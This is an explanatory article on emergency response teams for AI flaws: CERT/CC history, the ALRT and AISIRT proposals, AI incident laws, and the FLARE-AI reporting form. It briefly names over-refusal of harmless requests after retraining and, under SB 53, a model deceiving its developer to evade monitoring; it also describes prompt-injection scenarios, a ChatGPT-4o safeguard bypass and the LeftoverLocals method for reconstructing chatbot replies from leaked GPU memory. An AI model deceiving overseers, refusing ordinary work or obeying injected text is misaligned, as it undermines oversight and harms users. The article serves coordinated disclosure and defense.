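# Emergency response teams for AI incidents and vulnerabilities: the AI-CERT proposals

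## What a computer emergency response team does

A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of security problems in computer systems, warns the people affected and coordinates repairs. Governments, companies and universities run hundreds of these teams, many of them called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). Since 2023, researchers, companies and government advisers have proposed AI-CERTs, which would do the same work for artificial intelligence, and Carnegie Mellon University, where the first CERT began, has built one. The proposals borrow heavily from 38 years of practice in software security, but they run into difficulty where AI models behave differently from ordinary software.

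### From the Morris worm to a network of teams

The first CERT was a response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), when the whole internet had some 60,000. Experts at different sites worked on the problem separately, duplicating one another's work and reaching conflicting solutions. Afterwards an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote a memo recommending a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Twelve days after the worm, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh under a different name.

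When DARPA (1988) announced the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), it explained that networks and machines had become too varied for any single organization to keep enough expertise in-house. The center would therefore put experts in touch with each other, with affected users and with the authorities, and would serve as a prototype for teams elsewhere. The announcement gave it no power to issue orders to the owners of machines or the makers of software.

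Other teams soon followed, beginning with one at the US Department of Energy. When another worm struck in October 1989, differences in language, time zone and convention made it hard for the teams to work together, so in 1990 they formed an association, FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams). Houle (2007), in *FIRST*, counted 188 member teams in 41 countries. SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reported more than 820 in over 110 countries by January 2026, including national teams and those of Google, Airbus and Samsung. A national team serves a country, while a company's product security team handles flaws in what the company sells. Cooperation among teams has depended a good deal on personal trust, and Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, describe a tight-knit community that could not easily trust newcomers.

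### One vulnerability from report to public notice

CERT/CC coordinated the response to MadeYouReset, a vulnerability in many web servers that use HTTP/2, a protocol browsers use to fetch pages. HTTP/2 lets a browser open many requests, or streams, on one connection and cancel any of them, and a server can cap the number open at once. Three researchers at Tel Aviv University, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel, found a way around the cap. An attacker opens a stream and then sends a malformed control message, which makes the server cancel the stream. Many servers then count the stream as closed while the machines behind them keep working on the request. If the attacker repeats this fast enough, the server runs out of processor time or memory.

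A CERT/CC case starts with the *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, where the finder of a vulnerability enters the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs and, if possible, a working demonstration. Analysts check whether the report is correct and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the problem is minor or staff are short. According to *Report a Vulnerability*, CERT/CC gives priority to cases that involve several vendors, safety, critical or internet infrastructure, national security, or an industry new to disclosure. A finder with a simple case should contact the vendor directly.

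The team then looks for everyone whose product has the problem. Vendors share so many software components that Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, sees little use in treating multi-vendor cases as a separate category. The public record for MadeYouReset lists more than a hundred organizations and marks twelve as affected. Over half, including Apple and Google, were still listed as "unknown" in March 2026. Organizations with that status are not necessarily exposed. Cloudflare is also listed as "unknown", but the record links to Cloudflare's own article explaining how its earlier defences stopped the attack.

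CERT/CC tells the vendors privately and sets an embargo, during which all parties keep the matter quiet. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days, after which CERT/CC publishes whether or not a patch exists. This deadline is its main way to put pressure on vendors, since it cannot compel them to repair anything. CERT/CC defends the deadline on the grounds that large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that researchers who see no prospect of disclosure tend to publish on their own to make the vendor act. The parties can negotiate the length of the embargo. The earliest vendor statements on MadeYouReset date from 28 May 2025 and publication came on 13 August, so this embargo lasted at least 77 days.

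During that time the vendors wrote their own fixes. Fastly, which delivers web content for other companies, had finished by 2 June. Varnish Software released one fixed product on 19 June and the others on the day of publication. Some vendors needed no fix because they had responded to a similar attack in 2023 by limiting the total work a client could cause by any method. The working group that maintains the HTTP standard disputed the diagnosis, saying that the fault lay in particular implementations and not in the protocol, and CERT/CC published the objection.

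A vulnerability needs an identifier before publication so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. The identifier comes from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). More than 460 organizations can assign CVE entries, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A vendor with that authority normally assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products. CERT/CC assigns one when no vendor does, or when several vendors are involved and it is unclear which of them should. MadeYouReset has a shared identifier, CVE-2025-8671, and several vendor-specific ones, such as CVE-2025-48989 for the Apache Tomcat web server.

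Finally, CERT/CC sends a draft notice to the vendors and the finder, usually one to two weeks ahead, and publishes on the agreed day. Revisions can continue after publication; the MadeYouReset notice had reached its 29th by March 2026. A published patch doesn't protect anyone until the people running the software install it. For this reason, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between a vulnerable product and a vulnerable instance of it, meaning one particular machine. Reaching the owners of those machines is a separate task, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) identifies the shortage of reliable contact details as a central obstacle.

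### When an attack is already under way

An embargo makes sense only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Once they are using it, secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders, and CERT/CC's policy allows it to publish early. The work also shifts from disclosure, which is meant to get a product repaired, to incident response, which deals with particular systems under attack. Responders find out what the intruder has reached, isolate machines or block traffic, preserve evidence and restore service, often before they know how the intruder got in. An incident may involve no software vulnerability, since an intruder can get in with a stolen password.

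In the United States, the two kinds of work now have partly separate ways to submit reports. CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and in May 2026 it opened a public channel for proposing additions. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that submitters supply the CVE number, evidence of exploitation and advice on mitigation. CISA also said that after 17 November 2026 it would accept ordinary disclosures only through its own new platform, although CERT/CC continues to take reports itself.

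### How flaws in AI models differ

AI researchers need a broader vocabulary because much of what goes wrong with an AI system involves no attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, uses *flaw* as the widest term. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses in long conversations has a flaw, even if nobody has followed its advice. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could exploit to break a system's security. In January 2025, for example, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* listed a way to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o through its time and search functions.

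An *incident* is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as the arrest of the wrong person after a facial recognition error. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If an AI assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions and prepares to send a customer's records to a stranger, but an employee cancels the message, that is a near miss. Security teams might well count it as an incident, since Householder and colleagues include attempted violations. A shared AI reporting channel has to settle such differences in definition before its counts are of much use.

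A flaw in one model can spread in two ways, the first of which is through products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a single model reaches users through many products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, runs on its own website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' tools, such as the code editor Cursor. Each product may add its own instructions and filters, so a flaw may appear in one and stay hidden in another. To find the cause, the developer needs to know the model, the version and how the user reached it, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

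Flaws also recur in models from different companies. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes defeats a competitor's, probably because the companies train on overlapping text with similar methods. Longpre and colleagues call these universal flaws. A researcher who finds one must report it to each developer separately, because developers do not pass reports on by default. MadeYouReset posed the same problem, but CERT/CC drew up the list of vendors, and AI flaws have no equivalent coordinator.

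AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a software defect to particular lines of code and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set during training, and developers can seldom identify a piece to replace. They can filter the model's inputs and outputs, change its standing instructions or train it further. But a reworded prompt may get past a filter, and further training may make the model refuse harmless requests or alter its behaviour elsewhere. If the developer has released the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies. The example of the vendors who escaped MadeYouReset suggests limiting what a system can do, so that safety does not depend on blocking each new attack. Failing that, a response team may only be able to tell people to use a different model. CERT/CC's 2004 advice to use a different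 browser was controversial, and switching models could be costly for a company that has built its products on one.

### The duty to report and the capacity to respond

Reporting to CERT/CC is voluntary, but it has the staff and contacts to act on the reports it receives. A law can instead make reporting compulsory but leave the office that receives the reports with little ability to act on them. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed something in between, a voluntary US reporting hub for AI incidents that would cost $10–25 million a year. They wanted to place it at the standards agency NIST, which does not enforce rules, because companies might be more willing to share information with it. The hub's staff could follow up credible threats and alert other agencies, but others would still have to fix the problems.

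Even good reports can pile up. Six weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to search for software vulnerabilities, researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 in open-source projects. Of those rated high or critical, they had confirmed over 1,500, and almost 100 had patches, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. Some of that gap exists because repairs take time, but finding vulnerabilities is now plainly faster than fixing them.

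The main AI reporting duties come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

| Provision | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred |
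| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if it establishes a likely causal link sooner. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model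 trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay", ranging from 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, caused in one case by tampering with or theft of a model's weights and in the other by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to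 provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Of the four, this comes closest to a duty to report near misses. The ChatGPT-4o bypass would not by itself trigger a report under either law, because it was a vulnerability with none of these consequences.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the start date for listed uses such as hiring and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products already under EU safety law moved to 2 August 2028. The delay applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article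 73 probably has little to apply to until the new dates. The general-purpose model rules, including Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the amendment did not change duties already in force. The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office will receive serious incident reports under these new powers.

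Both laws require some follow-up to a report, though less than a CERT would provide. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate and correct the problem, and the national authority has seven days to take measures, which can include pulling a product from the market. The article does not require the authority to warn other companies whose models may share the flaw. California's emergency office reviews the reports it receives and, from 2027, must publish an anonymized summary each year, but SB 53 does not require it to coordinate repairs.

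A company that operates in both places must therefore describe the same event to different offices under different definitions. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a common format with 29 criteria for describing an incident and its effects. It has no response team and leaves the response to each country's policies and laws.

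## The rapid response team proposed in 2023 and the team Carnegie Mellon built

In July 2023, two deans at Carnegie Mellon, the university that hosts CERT/CC, called on the US government to create an AI-CERT named the AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT). A presidential advisory committee adopted the idea three months later. By then, Carnegie Mellon had started a narrower team, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which still operates.

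### The proposal for a federal team

The deans were Ramayya Krishnan, of the university's school of information systems and public policy, and Martial Hebert, of its school of computer science. In *Back to the future*, an opinion article for The Hill, Krishnan and Hebert (2023) proposed that ALRT catalog AI incidents and advise on responses, spread good safety practice, and test AI products for a voluntary seal of approval. They modeled it on CERT/CC, which other countries had copied. The proposal grew out of the university's conversations with lawmakers that summer, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU's Summer of AI Experts on the Hill*.

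The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, filled in the details that October. Under NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023), the Department of Commerce would lead a group of sponsoring agencies, with support from others such as Defense or Energy. ALRT would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), an organization that works for the government under long-term sponsorship but is separate from the ordinary agencies. NAIAC preferred this form because such a center can serve a government mission and still handle companies' confidential information. The team could also be set up quickly, since several existing centers could take on the work. CERT/CC had basic capabilities within months of its founding because it started inside an existing FFRDC.

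That center was the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon still runs. NAIAC did not choose a host for ALRT, but the institute was an obvious candidate, so the two deans were recommending a team that could benefit their own university. They were also more likely than most people to know how such a team works.

NAIAC listed six activities for ALRT. The one closest to a CERT's work was keeping a current list of alerts, events and risks unique to AI and helping others respond to them. NAIAC's examples included deepfake videos in circulation, systems that leak user information, criminal uses of AI and the effect of AI on the stability of financial markets. The other five activities were helping with testing, working on standards, training federal employees, planning research and cooperating internationally. The team would cover commercial, government and military systems, and would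 combine open work with classified work on biological, chemical and nuclear threats. NAIAC gave no budget for this very wide remit and proposed no power to demand reports or order repairs.

There is no public sign that the government ever created ALRT. In July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* said the AI community had lacked a formal way to report flaws until then, and mentioned recent federal calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The university had proposed ALRT, so it is unlikely to have written this if ALRT existed. CISA took a smaller step in January 2025 with a plan for companies to report AI security threats through its partnership with industry. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) noted that the agency's future was unclear because a new administration was due to take office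 six days later. The head of security at Scale AI, one of the partner companies, said the company would keep sharing information even if the program ended.

### What AISIRT does

AISIRT began part of its work in August 2023 and was fully operational in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). Carnegie Mellon announced the team on 28 November. The team has four components: an incident response element, tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a "situational awareness" service that tracks threats to AI systems. Its lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. The staff includes system and database administrators, network engineers, machine learning practitioners and threat intelligence researchers, and the team calls in specialists from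 the university and its partners when a case needs them.

Accounts of the team's scope differ a little. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* described a team that would cover all sorts of AI systems, from lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure. Six months later Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, who presented the team's work at the RSA security conference, described a focus on systems that defence and national security organizations use or have an interest in. Touhill, who directed the institute's CERT division, had said in an interview that the team took reports from government, industry and consumers because national security and the wider economy had become hard to separate.

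Those reports arrive through CERT/CC's ordinary vulnerability form. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Touhill said that CERT/CC shared information with more than 3,900 companies. This gives AISIRT a contact list that a new federal body would have needed years to build. He described reports of attacks on AI supply chains and algorithms, defects in hardware and software, and scans by outsiders trying to learn how AI systems were built. He gave no total, and all of these cases were under embargo at the time. Since 2026, AISIRT has also reviewed reports from FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form.

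| Activity | ALRT, as NAIAC proposed it | AISIRT |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and incidents | A list of risks unique to AI, including deepfakes and financial instability | Reports of attacks and vulnerabilities, through CERT/CC |
| Testing | Help for developers in ranking risks and verifying systems | Tools for finding vulnerabilities |
| Standards and good practice | Joint work with companies, standards bodies, agencies and civil society | A planned hub for defence and national security organizations |
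| Training | AI safety courses for federal employees | A recommendation that AI developers receive security training |
| Research | Priorities set with sponsors, industry and universities | Its own research on incident response and repair |
| International work | Capacity building and shared threat information | Contact with standards bodies abroad, through the institute |
| Sponsors | Commerce, with other agencies such as Defense or Energy | Defense and Homeland Security |

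AISIRT covers the security part of ALRT's proposed role reasonably well. It has not announced a seal of approval, and someone worried about a deepfake or a biased lending model would have little reason to contact it. Like CERT/CC, it depends on vendors' cooperation.

### LeftoverLocals

One case from AISIRT's first months shows how this process handles a problem in AI hardware. CERT/CC's coordinators ran the case, and the published accounts do not mention AISIRT. However, McIlvenny and Touhill later cited memory leaks of this kind among the threats that justified the team.

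The flaw was in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Programs on a GPU usually run one after another, and each can use a small, fast working area called local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not reliably clear this area between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same machine could therefore read whatever the previous program had left there. The attack took fewer than ten lines of code and usually required no special privileges.

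Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security firm Trail of Bits, used the leak to eavesdrop on a chatbot. On one large AMD chip, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a GPU program ran, which added up to 181 megabytes for a single question to a model with seven billion parameters. The attacker first compares the leaked data with open models to identify the one the victim is running, then watches for the model's last layer, which multiplies an input by fixed weights to produce the answer. The attacker can steal the input because it is small enough to fit in local memory. The weights are too large to steal this way, but anyone can download them if the model is open. Multiplying the two gives the attacker a close copy of the chatbot's reply.

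Trail of Bits reported the problem to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later CERT/CC began contacting vendors and set a provisional publication date of 11 December, which allowed about twice its default embargo period. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report that same week, and NVIDIA confirmed by the end of the month that its chips were not affected. The group grew to include Google, Microsoft and the Khronos Group, which writes standards for GPU programming. In November Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors wanted more time, giving them 125 days in total by the researchers' count.

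Apple did not respond until three days before publication, despite repeated attempts to reach it through CERT/CC. Intel never responded, though the two Intel chips the researchers tested showed no leak. Two days before publication, Google reported that some chips made by Imagination were affected too. The researchers had found no leak on their own Imagination device, so they would probably have missed this without the wider group.

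The repairs were incomplete on the day of publication. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and AMD was still looking for a fix. Apple had fixed its newest processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip still leaked when the researchers retested it on 10 January. Programmers could protect themselves by having each GPU program erase its local memory before finishing, but GPU code often sits deep inside libraries that few users can change. CERT/CC gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2023-4969 and advised people to install their vendors' updates. It expected that a full solution would require chip makers, library providers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies to work together.

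### Are AI vulnerabilities ordinary vulnerabilities?

After running AISIRT for six months, McIlvenny and Touhill listed "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" as one of their lessons. NAIAC had taken nearly the opposite position, since it wanted ALRT to cover only what was unique to AI and leave existing cybersecurity work alone.

LeftoverLocals supports the AISIRT view. It let one program read another's memory, which is an old kind of security failure. Researchers had found similar leaks in NVIDIA chips years before, and only the stolen material was new. Touhill argued more broadly that AI models run on software, so most of what goes wrong with them is familiar. Some of the reports he saw described "self-inflicted wounds" by developers who had skipped normal security engineering in a race to market.

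He also described two less familiar difficulties, both of which make it harder to confirm a report. An AI system can be so complex that responders struggle to tell an attack from a defect, and a model that keeps learning may never return to the state in which the problem occurred. An embargo on an AI vulnerability that nobody can patch has no natural end, and participants at a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) questioned how coordinated disclosure could work in such cases.

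Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee go further in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), arguing that many AI flaws need a process of their own. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An image generator that depicts doctors almost entirely as men damages none of these, even if its developer advertised it as free of demographic bias. A single example also proves less than it does in conventional software. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a method for getting any message past the filter is useful.

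Their process starts from a model card, in which the developer states the system's purpose and known limits. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope, a narrower definition than FLARE-AI's. The person reporting a flaw submits sample inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer decides whether the samples contradict the card, and can also reject them as statistically unrepresentative. The reporter may appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without publishing it. If the report succeeds, its samples become an automatic test for later versions of the model. These tests are a sensible answer to Touhill's worry about models that change, though they can only help with behaviour that someone has captured in samples.

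The developer writes the card, which is the weak point. Cattell and his co-authors acknowledge that the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse for their purposes, and a company could deliberately write a narrow one to keep complaints out. They propose bringing any widespread use of a model into scope even if the developer never mentioned it, but they don't say how widespread the use must be.

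Developers' current policies suggest that the gap is real. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors did not discuss AI in their policies, and only 16% specified which AI problems they would accept. Acceptance was low for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat a model's safeguards (27%), and for hallucinations (17%). NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that such failures do not fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA has an interest in this answer because it publishes models itself, but it largely agrees with Cattell and his co-authors on the wording of the definition.

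A separate process could also lose the technical details needed to stop the next attack. *Position* (2024) points out that AI incident laws require information about harm and impact but little about the security cause, and that most voluntary AI reporting schemes do not focus on security either.

A compromise between the two seems possible, given CERT/CC's own history. CERT/CC published a notice about a way to fool Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, although the flaw never received a CVE identifier. So a CERT can coordinate the response to a flaw in a model without first settling whether it belongs on the CVE list. But a CERT has no way to decide disputes over whether a model's behaviour is a flaw at all. An independent panel would be most useful for those disputes, though it would only have delayed the response to LeftoverLocals.

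### What the CVE list can show

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of those (1.05% of the total) were conventional vulnerabilities in the software that AI systems depend on. The rest (0.52% of the total) involved attacks specific to AI, such as feeding a model inputs designed to mislead it.

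This fits the AISIRT lesson, at least for the problems that reach the CVE list, but it cannot show how common AI flaws are. A biased model or a chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses normally gets no CVE entry, so a search of the list will make AI problems look like ordinary security problems even if many are not. The agents also had to work from short descriptions, and Maugeri recommends adding fuller advisories and other sources.

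Other counts differ widely. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* searched the list for words such as "PyTorch" and "prompt injection" and found 330 AI-related entries for 2025, up from 168 a year earlier. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 for the same year, more than Maugeri's approximate total for almost five years. All three counts are probably defensible under their own definitions, so none is a good basis for deciding how many staff an AI-CERT needs.

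### The load on coordinators in 2026

AISIRT shares its intake with CERT/CC, so reports about AI models compete for attention with all other reports. There are far more of those other reports in 2026, because AI tools have become good at finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software. By mid-April the CVE list had gained 18,247 entries for the year, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Jerry Gamblin, the analyst who made that count, forecast about 70,000 entries for the full year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. By August the software platform GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers that year, and CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported.

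Confirming a reported vulnerability now takes more effort than finding one. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) on 30 July, participants named triage as the main bottleneck. They described duplicates, inflated severity ratings and reports that cited functions missing from the software. Early in the year, many false reports were easy to recognize. The models then improved, and GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said the remaining bad reports had become so convincing that it could be easier to fix the supposed flaw than to disprove it. Daniel Larson of CISA said AI tools often find flaws in abandoned projects, where nobody is clearly responsible for assigning an identifier. He added that the suppliers who could confirm a report are also overloaded.

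Coordinators also use AI to draft notices, find contacts and reproduce problems. Most participants still reported growing backlogs, and many mentioned burnout. The CVE program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. That spreads out the work of assigning identifiers, but someone still has to check and fix the vulnerabilities.

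People who run the system disagree about how serious this is. Gamblin told the forum that talk of an apocalypse was harmful, because a longer list partly reflects better reporting and only a small share of entries needs urgent action. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA expected the program to "find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a member of its board, did not think it could keep up. Gamblin's point is useful to a company deciding what to patch, but it helps a coordinator less, because an analyst has to examine a report before knowing whether it needs urgent action.

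Staff shortages would affect an AI-CERT more than most teams, because a report about a model's behaviour may need many repeated tests. CERT/CC already turns away some valid cases when it is short of staff. Funding is also a weakness, because CISA supports both CERT/CC and the CVE list, and a cut to its budget could disrupt AISIRT's intake and the list at the same time. CISA's contract for running the list nearly expired in April 2025, though the agency now calls that funding secure.

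## Shared channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents: FLARE-AI and SAFE

AISIRT deals with AI problems that are also security problems. In March 2025, a group of 34 researchers proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center with a wider scope. It would accept reports of any flaw in a general-purpose AI system and pass each one to all the companies concerned. There is no public sign that the center has opened, but two projects from 2026 address parts of the same problem. FLARE-AI is an online form for sending one report to many recipients. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for companies to report incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

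### The proposed coordination center

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) explained that a researcher would send the center a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw is in what a model writes, the researcher should also report how often the bad output appears. The center would then send the report to everyone who might have to act, including data suppliers, developers and the sites that host models for download.

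Finding those recipients would be hard. Companies build general-purpose models into their products, often without telling the public, so nobody has a full list of which products use which models. Notifying many recipients also carries a risk, because a shared flaw can still be exploited in systems that have not yet fixed it.

The group also wanted legal protection for researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a researcher may need to do both to test a model. Longpre and Appel asked companies to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's published rules for testing. A company can make this promise by changing its terms. But the promise binds only that company, so someone who tests for the same flaw in several companies' models needs one from each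 company.

Many companies have nowhere to send a report in the first place. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a revised version of the vendor study cited earlier, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found 168 policies, and the other 96 companies (36%) had no reporting channel at all. They sorted all 264 companies into three groups:

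| Approach to AI reports | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive: the policy says which AI problems are in or out of scope | 46 | 17% |
| Silent: the policy does not mention AI problems | 115 | 44% |
| Restrictive: the company rejects AI reports or has no channel | 103 | 39% |

If all 96 companies without a channel belong to the restrictive group, only about seven companies in that group had a channel but refused AI reports. Most of the gap would then come from companies that have never addressed the matter, and a ready-made form and policy could help them more than companies that have decided to refuse.

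Companies that do address AI are most willing to accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security failures. Acceptance was 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71% for prompt injection, in which text from an outsider overrides a model's instructions. It was only 45% for harmful output. Yet most of the 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies concerned harmful or misleading content. The center's broad definition of a flaw would cover these cases, though a company could still decline to act on them.

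### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

In 2025, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* said the researchers planned a prototype website for standardized reports and were discussing a pilot of the center. Some of them released the website, FLARE-AI, as a demo in mid-2026.

To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and public incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the form from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide which reports to handle first.

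Eight of the 12 systems, including systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had some process for sharing reports with other organizations. But the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted detail. The team settled on six required fields and a longer optional version with up to 30, where most questions appear only when relevant. Academic researchers pointed out that a flaw such as a chatbot flattering its users may look minor in one conversation but do serious harm across society, so the form asks about the two kinds of severity separately.

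To see how the form works, suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant send a user's calendar to a stranger. She tries the same text on another company's assistant, and it works there too.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and she answers no, because she has used only her own accounts. The second is whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and she answers yes. The third is whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes, the form would direct her to the proper authorities and would not accept her report, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Her answers classify the report as a vulnerability report, so the form adds questions about how an attacker might use the flaw.

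She then completes the six required fields:

| Field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An identifier for her; contact details are optional |
| System | Both assistants, with their versions |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection |
| Description | Hidden text on a web page makes the assistant send out calendar entries |
| Impact | Loss of privacy |
| Time | When she ran the test |

She can also add the steps to reproduce the leak, the number of attempts that succeeded and the date when she intends to publish.

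FLARE-AI saves the answers in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. The entry for each assistant can link to the developer's page about that version, so two databases can match their records even if they write the model's name differently.

The labels also determine which recipients the form suggests. In this case it would probably select both developers and CERT/CC. It can also convert the report into CERT/CC's format. If someone had already been harmed, it would suggest incident databases too. The researcher can change the selection or download the file and send it herself.

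She may have to do the latter for most recipients. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. They estimated that filling in separate forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The time FLARE-AI saves will depend largely on how many recipients join.

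FLARE-AI does not investigate reports or repair flaws. It also does not negotiate an embargo between the two developers in this example, so one might fix its assistant and announce the fix while the other's is still vulnerable. CERT/CC could negotiate one if it accepted the case. Sending a report through FLARE-AI does not satisfy a company's legal duties either. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination and say it does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

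The FLARE-AI team had tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. The tests revealed confusing terms and missing options, but the team had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could lengthen coordinators' queues, because sending a report to ten organizations becomes almost as easy as sending it to one. But well-organized reports should take less time to check, and some of the researchers suggested software to group near-identical reports. It isn't yet clear whether the time saved would outweigh the extra reports.

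### SAFE: learning from incidents

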